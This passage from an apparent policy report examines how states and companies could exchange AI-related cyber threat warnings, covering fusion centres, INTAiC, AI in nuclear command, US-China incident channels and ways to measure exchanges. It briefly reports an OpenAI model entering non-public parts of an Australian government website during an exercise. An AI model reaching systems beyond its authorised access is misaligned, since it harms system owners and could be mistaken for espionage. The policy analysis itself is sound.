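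Close allies could probably take part in such a centre, but not on equal terms. It would be easiest for American officials to release tearlines to them after the usual disclosure review. A cleared British or Canadian liaison officer could also work at the centre and see selected reports, if the companies agreed to share their information with a foreign official. An ally could instead set up its own centre and exchange reports with the American one, which would let it protect its own sources and talk to its own companies.

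Each option gives the United States control over what leaves the American centre. Allies may accept this because the records they want are often in California, beyond the reach of their own reporting laws. But in September the White House asked companies to delay giving new models to Britain's institute, which suggests that even a close ally might have to wait. A more distant state would probably get only the public warning.

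### INTAiC and the use of voluntary data

The Paris Peace Forum chose a design that needs no classified data. In July 2026 it launched INTAiC, the network behind the white paper discussed earlier. The network brings together companies, public agencies, researchers and civil society. The Forum describes it as a "periodic synthesis" of what partners already publish or choose to contribute, rather than a real-time exchange, and says each partner keeps control of its own data.

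The white paper lists five kinds of source:

- patterns of misuse that model developers see;
- the behaviour of malware and phishing campaigns;
- data on which software flaws attackers exploit or are likely to exploit;
- prices and products on criminal markets;
- anonymised records of harm to different sectors.

A government could contribute to such a collection without mentioning an informant. It could also compare the public result with its own secret reports. If the public result missed a trend that an intelligence service could see, officials would have a reason to look for information they could release.

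CyberScoop's *French nonprofit starts global intelligence and research hub for AI cyber threats* instead lists an international quick-response coalition among the project's top goals. The project could pursue both aims, since people who meet to combine old data may also call one another in an emergency. But its own white paper rules out real-time exchange, so a hospital that needs a warning today should not rely on the network.

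Voluntarily shared data also have gaps. The Paris Peace Forum's *INTAiC* lists contributors including Microsoft, the Cyber Threat Alliance and Orange Cyberdefense, but not Anthropic or OpenAI, though more were expected to join. If the main developers of frontier models contributed little, the network would have to infer much of the attackers' AI use from the later stages of their attacks.

Combining finished reports can also count the same attack twice. Suppose one security firm reports 60 AI-enabled attacks in a quarter and another reports 50. If 20 attacks appear in both sets, the firms have seen 90 attacks, not 110. The overlap also helps to estimate the total number of attacks, including those both firms missed. The first firm saw 20 of the second firm's 50 attacks, or 40 per cent. If it also saw 40 per cent of all attacks, the total was about 150. That estimate is too low if both firms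 tend to notice the same conspicuous attacks. The firms could count the overlap with private set intersection, but nobody can calculate it from the two totals alone.

The network plans to publish a yearly AI-Cyber Threat Index as its main product. The Index is meant to assess how effective the misuse of AI is, how much capability it gives attackers and what harm it causes. The Paris Peace Forum said it would release the first edition at its meeting on 10–11 November 2026, but it is unclear whether the Index appeared on time. Even if it did, a yearly publication would be more useful for setting budgets than for blocking an attack.

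### How the hosts compare

The table gives rough judgements for each host. The speeds are for passing on information under existing rules, which is usually much faster than agreeing on new rules.

| Host | Who belongs | Mandate | Secret material? | Speed | Skill with AI threats | Who can block a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Mechanism | 193 states | Cyber security between states | No | Hours for a call through the directory | Limited | Any state |
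| AI institutes' network | Nine states and the EU | Testing advanced AI | No common system | Weeks or months | High for models | Members whose cooperation is needed |
| Five Eyes | Five states | Intelligence and security | Yes | Hours | High | The supplier of a report |
| NATO | 32 states | Collective defence | Yes | Hours | High for military systems | Any member |
| EU networks | 27 states | Mainly civilian cyber security | Limited | About a day | Varies by state | Enough states to stop an EU law |
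| INTERPOL | 196 countries | Ordinary crime | Police information | Hours | Varies by country | No single country |
| FIRST | More than 700 teams | Incident response | No | Hours | High for incidents | No single state |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Frontier AI safety and security | Company secrets | Possibly hours | High for models | The company with the data |
| INTAiC | Companies, agencies and researchers | Misuse of AI in cyberspace | No, by design | Yearly | High, with gaps | Each partner, for its own data |
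| US fusion centre (proposed) | US government and AI companies | Misuse of AI | Yes | Not yet known | Potentially high | Mainly the US government |
| IAEA database | 145 states | Radioactive material | Restricted, not classified | Days or months | High for nuclear plants | Usually any member, though a vote is possible |

No host combines wide membership with the ability to hold secrets, and the risk of leaks makes this unlikely to change.

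### One forum or several

With a single forum, members would need only one contact list and one set of rules, and analysts could compare all the records in one place. Small states would benefit most because they have few specialists. EU Cyber Direct notes that a delegation without enough staff to cover the UN Mechanism's two thematic groups is "formally included and practically excluded". Such a delegation would find ten forums much harder to cover.

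In a single forum, states could safely share only what they would trust every member to see. State A would have to withhold the secret network addresses or send them to every member, perhaps including the government behind the attack. With several forums, it could give the addresses to close allies, send the file fingerprint and the mitigation to incident response teams, and put the general technique in a UN repository if one existed. A count of such attacks could later go into an index like INTAiC's.

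The strongest reason to prefer a single forum is that every link between forums can add delay and another chance of a leak. The delay and the leak risk both depend on how the sender uses the links. Suppose three forums need 2, 10 and 24 hours to approve a warning. The last recipients get it after 36 hours if each forum waits for the one before it, but after 24 if State A prepares all three versions at the start and sends them at the same time.

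The same approach reduces leaks because only the first host needs to hold the detailed report, but it gives State A more work at the start.

Sharing a warning through several forums can also make it look like several warnings. State C might receive State A's warning from an ally, from FIRST and from the UN, and conclude that three observers had seen the same attack. Adding a line that says the warning may repeat one from another forum is safer than giving every version the same identifier. If State C needs to know whether it is a repeat, its point of contact can ask. Asking is easier if each state appoints the same office as its contact in as many forums as it can.

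## Exchanges between rivals over military and nuclear systems

The IAEA cannot host exchanges about nuclear weapons because its mandate is civilian, and few states would discuss their nuclear forces in front of its roughly 180 members. Rivals that want to share information about these forces have to do so directly or in small groups. They have a strong reason to try, because an error in one state's systems could destroy the other state.

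### Why nuclear command is the hardest case

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the systems a state uses to direct its nuclear forces. They warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry orders to missiles, submarines and aircraft. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), explains that the term covers different things in different states. In China it refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American definition includes the whole infrastructure for monitoring, planning, making decisions and directing forces. Most details are classified, so outsiders have only an approximate picture of these systems, according to *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, a policy brief by Saltini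 (2025) for an EU seminar.

These differences make abstract warnings hard to write. Any hospital knows what "a remote-access program" is, but two nuclear powers may have few components that both would recognise from a general description, and a more precise description could reveal the sender's design.

A weakness in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) can do more damage to deterrence than a weakness in the weapons. Suppose a state has 100 missiles, each with a 10 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack. If they survive or fail independently, the chance that none survives is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about one in 38,000. But suppose a rival learns of a flaw that gives the rival a 10 per cent chance of cutting the link that carries the launch order. The chance of no retaliation is at least 10 per cent, however many missiles the state has.

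News of such a flaw could tempt the rival to strike before the owner repairs it. The owner might respond by planning to launch at the first warning of an attack, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. A leak could therefore do harm even if nobody exploited the flaw.

States may also have very little time to correct a mistake. In May 2025 India fired cruise missiles at targets that included an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody could consult a rival in that time, so any useful information has to reach the other side beforehand.

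### How AI could contribute to a nuclear mistake

States are considering using AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), mainly to warn of attacks, adjust targets and help leaders make decisions. AI could give leaders more time by sorting sensor data faster, but it could also report an attack that isn't happening or miss a real one. In 1983, a partly automated Soviet system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

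Engineers have little data to train a model on because there have been few nuclear crises. An attacker could tamper with that data, as State E did with State D's vehicle classifier. Officers might also come to accept a model's advice without question, which researchers call automation bias. A human would then control the decision in name only. Saltini adds that an error can also enter NC3 from an intelligence system that feeds it.

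In February 2025, Saltini considered the models of the time too unreliable, too opaque and too open to attack for this work. Models have improved a great deal since, but there are still few real nuclear crises to learn from. Her main proposal, that an AI failure should never lead to catastrophe, applies however good the models are. She would judge each system by the model's flaws, the task it performs, and the human control and backups around it.

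### What rivals could still tell each other

Nuclear planners want weapons that always work when the leader orders their use and never work otherwise. Rivals have opposed interests in the first goal but share the second. A state gains nothing by helping a rival's missiles launch reliably, but it very much wants the rival's warning system not to report a satellite fault as an attack. As a rough rule, a state can share information that helps prevent unwanted launches, but should withhold anything that could help an enemy block a launch the state has ordered.

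In a hypothetical case, State J uses an AI model to recognise missile launches in satellite data. After engineers update a sensor's software, the model reports launches with 99 per cent confidence, but an operator checks the radar and finds nothing. State J could later tell its rival, State K: "A model that reads sensor data can give wrong results with high confidence after a change to the sensor. Retest it after every change, and check its alarms against a different kind of sensor." The message mentions no satellite, date or incident. The same advice would apply to a model that monitors a power station, so State J need not mention nuclear forces.

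State J should repair its own model before telling State K about the fault. If State K learned of the fault while it lasted, it might guess that State J's operators had begun to ignore alarms.

| What to exchange | Example | Use to the recipient | Main risk to the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category of failure | A model stays confident after its sensor changes | It can look for the same fault at home | A hint that the sender had the fault |
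| Test principle | Retest after every change | It can improve its own tests | Small, if test data and thresholds stay secret |
| Statement of what AI may not do | No AI model may order a launch | It has less reason to fear a launch at machine speed | Attention to the functions left out |
| Crisis contact | An office that answers day and night | It can ask before it reacts | The rival may use the contact to probe or deceive |

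Su and colleagues want nuclear powers to identify which features of AI they find destabilising, agree on principles for testing, publish national declarations and adapt their crisis hotlines. They also suggest banning autonomous nuclear weapon systems while no state is known to operate one. The ban might have to cover every autonomous platform that can carry nuclear as well as conventional arms, since a state could otherwise claim that a nuclear system was conventional.

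The effect of a statement about what AI may not do depends heavily on its wording. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording still allows states to use AI to warn of an attack or recommend targets. France, Britain and the United States had made a broader commitment in 2022, to human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. Russia has made no similar statement, although the commander of its missile forces has said that replacing a human in the decision is currently impractical.

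### Where they could talk

When Saltini wrote, no forum focused mainly on AI in nuclear forces. Su and colleagues consider creating one unrealistic while relations between nuclear powers are so poor. Both therefore look to existing forums.

| Forum | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Talks among the five recognised nuclear weapon states (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) | Small, and every member runs NC3 | Leaves out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan |
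| Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | Bring in states without nuclear weapons and outside experts | Only four nuclear-armed states backed the 2024 text on human control, and China did not |
| Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND), a US-led initiative | Informal; one of its groups has begun to discuss AI in nuclear decisions | Some states take part more actively than others |
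| Reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear and non-nuclear states both take part | Four nuclear-armed states stay outside |
| US-China talks | The two leading AI powers | Depend heavily on the wider relationship |

The five-state talks seem best suited to sharing categories of failure, because each participant has systems to check for them. The REAIM summits and CEND are better suited to general principles, though even those can cause disputes. In 2023 the United States removed a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons from its declaration on military AI because, according to Saltini, some states without nuclear weapons feared that the sentence would legitimise such weapons. Advice on how to test a model might avoid that dispute, since it does not address who should have nuclear weapons.

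### Deception and useful ambiguity

A recipient may suspect that a rival's warning is a trick. State J could invent a fault so that State K wastes months looking for it or takes a working system out of service. State K should therefore consider how much it would lose by following the advice if the warning were false. Suppose it gives the warning a 5 per cent chance of being true, and ignoring a true warning would mean a loss of 100 units. The expected loss from ignoring the warning is then 5 units. State K should run a test if that means a loss of 1 unit, but refuse to switch off a radar if that means a loss of 20. Rivals should therefore recommend only tests that the recipient can run without weakening its defences.

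A state could also lie about what it keeps out of AI's reach, and Saltini notes that there is no simple way to check. A zero-knowledge proof might show that a program has some property, but it could not show that the state runs no other program. State K would therefore be unwise to relax its defences because of State J's promise. The promise may still have some effect inside State J, because officials can cite it as a rule when somebody proposes a risky system.

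The objection about ambiguity is harder to answer, because some states think a rival is easier to deter if it cannot be sure how they would respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. A state with a system like that might weaken deterrence by announcing that a human could always refuse to fire. It could instead limit its statement to AI models and say nothing about who holds authority after an attack. A rival would still be unsure whether the state would retaliate, but would have less reason to strike first out of fear that the state's computers might start a war by accident.

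### A study of where rivals could cooperate

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for areas of AI safety research in which working with a rival would be least dangerous. Thurnherr, who devised the three tiers for AI safety institutes, was one of the researchers. They considered four risks:

- cooperation might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere;
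- it might help the rival catch up;
- it might expose other sensitive information;
- it might give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The table condenses their discussion of four areas into rough ratings.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Usually low | Low for facts both sides know | Medium | Medium |
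| Shared protocols | Low | Low | Low if general | Low |
| Infrastructure | Medium | Low to medium | Depends on the system | High |
| Evaluation | Low | High for some methods | Depends on the subject | Depends on access |

Verification can limit disclosure because it confirms an existing claim without having to uncover anything new. The study compares it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector in a data centre could still learn how its security works, and a rival could plant a flaw in a jointly built tool. The study suggests developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

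Shared protocols work well because they put into writing what all sides already know. The main danger is that states often try to bend international standards to their own advantage. Infrastructure such as computing power can be used for almost any purpose, including harmful ones. Evaluating a model can require methods that draw out its most dangerous abilities, and a rival could use those methods to improve its own models.

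The study compared risks and left the benefits for later work. It also dealt with AI safety research in general, so its findings apply only partly to nuclear forces. Verification looks much harder for nuclear forces, because inspectors would need to see a launch system to confirm that it contains no AI. Protocols transfer better. For example, the study suggests a common definition of an AI incident with rules on who should hear about it, which would be useful to any two rivals with a hotline.

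The study describes the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command systems as well. This goes beyond the sentence Saltini quotes and shows how easily a short promise can be broadened when it is repeated.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. SIPRI's report dates cooperation on them to the 1980s, but the United States was already fitting the locks in the 1960s. Both governments wanted to avoid an unauthorised launch, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

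The idea of locking nuclear weapons with codes was useful to the Soviet Union even without the design details. Soviet engineers who understood the principle could build their own lock and choose their own codes, without using any American parts.

Sharing became harder as the technology became more complex. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States considered offering Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons. Modern locks are built deep into a weapon, so explaining them could reveal how the weapon works. Pakistani officials also feared a hidden switch that would let Americans disable their arsenal. The United States instead provided training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites. An AI model resembles these modern locks because nobody can reliably search its billions of parameters for a hidden fault. It would therefore be reckless for a state to accept a model from a rival, though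 it could accept advice on how to test one.

Safety measures might also make a rival bolder, because a state that trusts the locks on its weapons may keep more weapons ready to fire. The United States evidently thought an unauthorised launch was the greater danger, though that judgement seems hard to prove or disprove.

Political disputes can end even a careful exchange. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on guarding and tracking nuclear material. The work stopped around 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

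### Warnings of terrorist attacks

A 2015 directive gives American intelligence agencies a "duty to warn". If they learn of a credible and specific threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap somebody, they must warn the intended victim, even a foreigner, unless doing so would put sources and methods at too much risk. In early 2024 they warned two rivals, Iran and Russia.

| | Iran, January 2024 | Russia, March 2024 |
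|---|---|---|
| What the United States disclosed | A private warning of a terrorist threat inside Iran | A public alert about large gatherings in Moscow, including concerts, and a private warning |
| How the recipient responded | No reply, according to a US official | President Putin called Western warnings provocative and likened them to blackmail |
| What happened | Bombs killed more than 90 people in Kerman on 3 January | Gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue, on 22 March |
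| Dispute over detail | US officials said the warning was specific enough to be useful | American press reports said the private warning named the venue; Russia's security service called the information general |

Neither government has published the text of the private warnings, so outsiders cannot tell how specific they were. Each side also had a motive for its version. American officials wanted to show that they had done their duty, and the Russian service had to explain why it had failed to prevent the attack.

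On 7 March, the US embassy in Moscow issued a public alert telling Americans to avoid crowds for the next 48 hours. The attack came 15 days after the alert, when the warning already looked like a false alarm. A sender who is unsure of the date should say so, and should tell the recipient when the threat has passed.

A rival may ignore even a detailed warning. Putin dismissed the warnings three days before the attack, when Russian officials may already have had the name of the venue. But in 2017, when relations were also poor, Russia acted on information from the CIA about a planned attack in St Petersburg, and Putin called President Trump to thank him. Three cases are too few to show why a recipient acts on one warning and not another, but they do show that a vague warning gives a suspicious recipient an easy excuse to ignore it, and that both sides may later need a record of what the sender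 said.

Terrorism is also an easier subject for rivals to exchange warnings about than nuclear command. The United States and Russia had a common enemy in Islamic State, and the warnings revealed nothing about American defences. The duty to warn would cover few cyber threats, because most endanger data or money rather than people. It might apply if an agency learned of a plan to shut down life-support machines in a foreign hospital.

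### US-China and US-Russia channels in late 2026

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States uses the term "SI incidents", because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and China uses "AI incidents". The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

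The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail in November, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is close to the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues favour. However, China's public summary did not list that work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what should happen after an alert.

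After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a plan once a day. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also opposed global rules on AI in Shenzhen, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. A bilateral channel therefore looks more likely to last than a treaty.

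The United States and China may need the channel soon. EconoTimes reports that in June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. Australia is an American ally, but if the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its staff might have mistaken this for espionage. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns of this kind of misreading because Washington and Beijing have not agreed on when to report an incident or how to respond to one.

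A useful first alert could be very short. For example, State J could tell State K: "An AI agent from a company in our territory has entered one of your networks. No government body ordered this. The company will shut it down at 14:00." If State K's logs show that the activity stops at 14:00, it knows that the message came from somebody who could control the agent, but not that the intrusion was an accident. State J could also promise to explain more within a week and withhold details about the company and the model until then.

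The people who answer also need practice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. Routine test messages would help build that habit. If the channel carried a message every week, an observer who noticed traffic on it also could not conclude that something had gone wrong.

In an older arrangement, from 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to exchange technical information about malicious software, send urgent questions about cyber incidents through the centres that already handled nuclear notifications, and open a direct telephone line between senior officials. The Obama administration used this system in 2016 to complain about Russian interference in the US election. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a Russian official said that the United States had closed the two countries'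 cyber security channel. They do not appear to have set up an equivalent of the US-China channel for AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026), Trump, Xi and Putin were due to meet in China in November 2026. The meeting would give them a chance to discuss such a channel.

### China's rule on reporting vulnerabilities

States can use a hotline to report an incident, but telling China about a software flaw is riskier because of Chinese law. Since September 2021, companies that supply software or network equipment in China have had to report any flaw in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of it. If a fix takes 30 days, the ministry knows about the flaw at least 28 days before users can protect themselves. The rule also forbids sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

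The ministry has shown that it expects to be told about software flaws early. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a program that much of the world's software relied on, and reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintains the program. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because Alibaba had not promptly told the ministry too.

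Foreign governments worry that Chinese intelligence services use the reports. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably helped China's state hackers obtain more previously unknown flaws. The evidence is indirect, because outsiders can see only that the hackers used more such flaws after the rule took effect.

The rule affects exchange in both directions. An American company that reports a flaw in a Chinese-made router to its maker should assume that the Chinese government will know within two days, but if the company stays silent, the router's owners, including Americans, remain exposed. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in American software can tell its maker but is not allowed to tell a foreign incident response team or a shared database until the details are public. The rule may not cover methods of getting round an AI model's safeguards, because they may not count as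 flaws in a network product.

China also has grounds for suspicion, because American agencies keep some flaws secret for their own use too, and the NSA has reportedly proposed a "first look" at AI companies' findings on cryptography. Neither government can expect the other to use a report of an unfixed flaw only for defence. They can still exchange incident alerts, principles for testing and broad mitigations, and withhold the details of a flaw until users have had time to install the fix.

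## Judging whether an exchange works

Threat information exchanges exist to prevent attacks, but nobody can count the attacks they prevent. Members can instead measure how much they send, how quickly they send it and what recipients do with it. They can report this without disclosing classified information, because the exchange's host needs only numbers and answers to a few checkbox questions.

### Six measures

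| Measure | How to take it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members reporting | The host counts the senders in its log | One trivial report counts as much as a hundred good ones, and a silent member may have had no incidents |
| Delay from discovery to release | Senders give the number of days, without dates | Senders decide when the clock starts, and warnings they never release don't count |
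| Share of items new to recipients | Recipients tick "new" or "already known" | False items are usually new, and a state may hide what it already knew |
| Share acted on | Recipients tick a box when they search, block or repair something | Polite recipients tick too often, and automatic blocking counts as action |
| False alarms | Recipients report matches that proved harmless | A recipient that never searches has no false alarms |
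| Leaks | Members report the leaks they know of | Some leaks stay undetected, and a forum with nothing sensitive has little to leak |

The first measure is the easiest to take but the hardest to interpret, as the many states that report nothing to the IAEA's trafficking database show. The fourth is probably the most useful, but recipients may not want to admit how many warnings they ignored. Secret sharing could let them reveal only their combined total.

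A host can also test whether members are able to use a warning. Every quarter, it could ask each member to put a harmless file on one computer, then send out the file's fingerprint as if it were a real indicator. The host would then measure how many members find the file and how long they take.

### An invented exchange after one year

An invented exchange with 40 member states receives 12,000 items in a year. State L's automated feed supplies 11,400 of them, officials in 12 other states write the other 600, and the remaining 27 states send nothing.

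| | Whole exchange | State L's feed | The other 12 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items sent | 12,000 | 11,400 | 600 |
| Median delay | 1 hour | 1 hour | 16 days |
| New to most recipients | 1,500 (12.5%) | 1,140 (10%) | 360 (60%) |
| At least one recipient acted | 264 (2.2%) | 114 (1%) | 150 (25%) |
| At least one false alarm | 924 (7.7%) | 912 (8%) | 12 (2%) |
| Known leaks | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The host should score State L's feed and the written reports separately, because combined figures can be accurate but misleading. Members shared 12,000 items with a typical delay of one hour, but recipients acted on only about one item in 45, and the delay figure describes only State L's feed. If the 12 other states left, the volume would fall by 5 per cent, but the number of items that anyone acted on would fall by 57 per cent.

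### The record of a US exchange

Volume was a similarly misleading measure of Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that CISA set up in 2016. It passes indicators and defensive measures from computer to computer among American agencies, companies and foreign partners, including governments. The figures below come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of CISA's parent department.

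| Year | Items shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The jump in 2024 came mainly from one company that joined in March, so it is weak evidence of a recovery. That company supplied 89 per cent of the items in the public collection and 83 per cent of those in the collection for federal agencies. Without its items, the total would have been about 1.5 million. The total also adds the collections together, and the company put more than 4 million items in each of these two. If they were the same items, the total counts them twice.

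Volume had earlier fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, also mainly because of one contributor, a federal agency that stopped sharing over security concerns, according to SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA*. Participation gave an earlier sign of trouble, halving in 2021, when volume fell by only 18 per cent.

High volume did not mean high quality either. Volume peaked in 2020, yet an audit of 2019 and 2020 found that the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. Participants later told CISA that picking out the items relevant to their sector was harder than dealing with the number of items. Some avoided unsorted data altogether. Labeling items by sector may therefore help participants more than sending them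 many more indicators, and a sector label usually reveals little.

Cost per item is no better a measure. The service costs about $1 million a month to run. If it cost the same in 2023 and 2024, the cost per item fell from about $11 to little more than $1, mostly because one company joined.

The audit offers only weak evidence that the service works. DHS OIG asked 135 participants for their views and heard from 10, all private. Those it interviewed found the service useful, but satisfied users may have been more willing to answer. The auditors also checked 17 unclassified items from each year and judged them all timely and adequate. Even if the samples were random, finding no failures among 17 items is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16 per cent. Neither check shows whether an item stopped an attack.

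CISA's experience with classified indicators is more relevant to exchanges between states. It shared 2,315 classified items with a few critical infrastructure partners in 2023 but none in 2024, having decided that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff time "than any assumed successes warranted". This was one agency's judgement about its domestic partners, and allied intelligence services might reach a different one. Still, it suggests that a state should try to write a releasable version before paying for more recipients to get security clearances.

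### What studies of threat feeds measure

Researchers have compared commercial and public threat feeds, which are regular lists of indicators. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) summarises a comparison by Li and colleagues that used six measures:

- volume;
- differential contribution, the share of one feed's items that another feed lacks;
- exclusive contribution, the share that no other feed has;
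- latency, or delay;
- accuracy;
- coverage, the share of the whole threat that a feed captures.

Most of the feeds had no overlap, and many of their items were false positives. Another study compared what two leading commercial providers knew about the same 22 groups of attackers and found almost no indicators in common. Defenders use an average of 7.7 providers to try to fill such gaps, according to research cited in *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023). More feeds also bring more false alarms, which waste analysts' time as the hospital's behavioural rule did.

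Low overlap between feeds can mean that each covers a different part of the threat, or that much of what they list is wrong. The usual tests don't distinguish well between these explanations. *Discerning Reliable Cyber Threat Indicators for Timely Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023), a study of indicators on Twitter, counts an indicator as correct if other services also report it as malicious, so a genuine threat that no other service has found would fail the test.

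*TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects indicators from social media in several languages. Six public feeds each lacked between 83.0 and 99.6 per cent of the system's items. Of the 1,126 items that did appear in the feeds, the system found 18.7 per cent first. The low overlap shows that the system covers different sources, but not that its extra items are correct. An exchange could test its own new items by counting how many another observer has confirmed after three months, though some correct items would still be unconfirmed.

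### Signs of failure

Recipients may mark a report as new but do nothing with it, either because it is too vague to use or because they don't have enough staff. The figures look the same in both cases, so the host should ask a few recipients what else they would have needed to know.

After a leak, worried states may leave indicators out of their reports before they start sending fewer reports. A host could detect this by tracking the share of each sender's reports that include a usable indicator or mitigation. If the share drops suddenly, the host should ask the sender privately what happened.

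Recipients can check their own logs to see whether a warning came late. If 15 of 20 matches for an indicator are older than the warning, it could have prevented at most five, though it may still help recipients remove an intruder who is already inside. Flaw reports can arrive late too. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) says that Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI included 18 that maintainers, the people who look after a program's code, had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

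Senders can reduce delay by accepting more mistakes. Attacks now unfold so quickly that David Imbordino, who directs the NSA's cyber security work, wants the government and industry to share information even when they are less sure of it, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Public-Private Threat Sharing Could Give Defenders an Edge*. Faster release will probably raise the false alarm rate, so a host should judge delay and the false alarm rate together.

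### Members who take but do not give

A member that receives everyone's reports but sends none benefits without taking on the work and risk of reporting. In the invented payoffs below, sending a report lowers the sender's payoff by 2 units, for staff time and risk, and raises the recipient's by 3. State M's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | State N shares | State N withholds |
|---|---|---|
| State M shares | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
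| State M withholds | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

Both states are better off if both share than if neither does. But whether or not State N shares, State M does better by withholding. It gets 3 instead of 1 if State N shares, and 0 instead of −2 if State N withholds. The same is true for State N. In a forum of 40, a report worth 3 to each of the other 39 members creates 117 units of benefit, none of which goes to the sender.

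#### Reciprocity

A state gains less from withholding if doing so ends the exchange. Let *p* be the chance that another round follows each one. If both states always share, State M can expect 1/(1 − *p*) units in total. If State M withholds once and State N then stops sharing for good, State M gets 3 units. Sharing is at least as good as withholding when *p* is two-thirds or more, which helps explain why long-standing allies share more easily than states that meet in a temporary forum.

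Strict reciprocity penalizes states that have nothing to report and encourages others to send worthless items to meet a quota. Some federal agencies told CISA that they could not produce anything new and valuable for others. An exchange could let such members contribute by testing mitigations or by saying which warnings they used. Senders also benefit from this feedback. Stephanie Crowe, head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, told the same conference as Imbordino that companies often don't hear what the government did with their information, and that giving them feedback has been important in building their trust.

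#### Tiered access

A host could give the full report only to members that share, and an abstract version worth 0.5 to the rest. If State N shares, State M gets 1 by sharing and only 0.5 by withholding. But if State N withholds, State M still does better by withholding too. Tiered access can therefore keep an exchange going, but to start one, some state has to share first at a loss, probably a large state that values the relationship.

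The method also works only if the abstract version is worth less than 1. This gives the host a reason to make the abstract version less useful, which would hurt states such as Vanuatu that need warnings but have few to share. Urgent mitigations should go to every member, regardless of tier.

#### Anonymous submission

Anonymity reduces what a state loses by sharing. If it removes 1.5 of the 2 units lost, each state gets 2.5 when both share. A state that withholds while the other shares still gets 3, so each is still tempted to withhold, but reciprocity now works even if the chance of another round is only one in six.

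Reciprocity and tiered access both require someone to know who contributed. CISA's service hides the sender's name from other participants, but CISA can know it. A state would have to trust the exchange's host with its name, which it might do when reporting a criminal attack but not one it discovered by spying.

The balance of risks and benefits also differs from one pair of members to the next. *Thoughts*, a blog post by josephtlucas, who took part in a CISA exercise on AI incidents, suggests that the perceived risks of sharing may outweigh the benefits, and that incentives vary even within the public and private sectors. The post concludes that one protocol for everybody is hard to define. This is one person's impression, but it fits the American record, in which some federal agencies wanted to share only with other federal agencies.

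### Hostile and careless false reports

A hostile member could report the address of a hospital booking service as an attacker's server. Hospitals that automatically block reported addresses would then lose access to their own bookings. A careless member can do the same harm by passing on an address that attackers have abandoned and an innocent company now uses.

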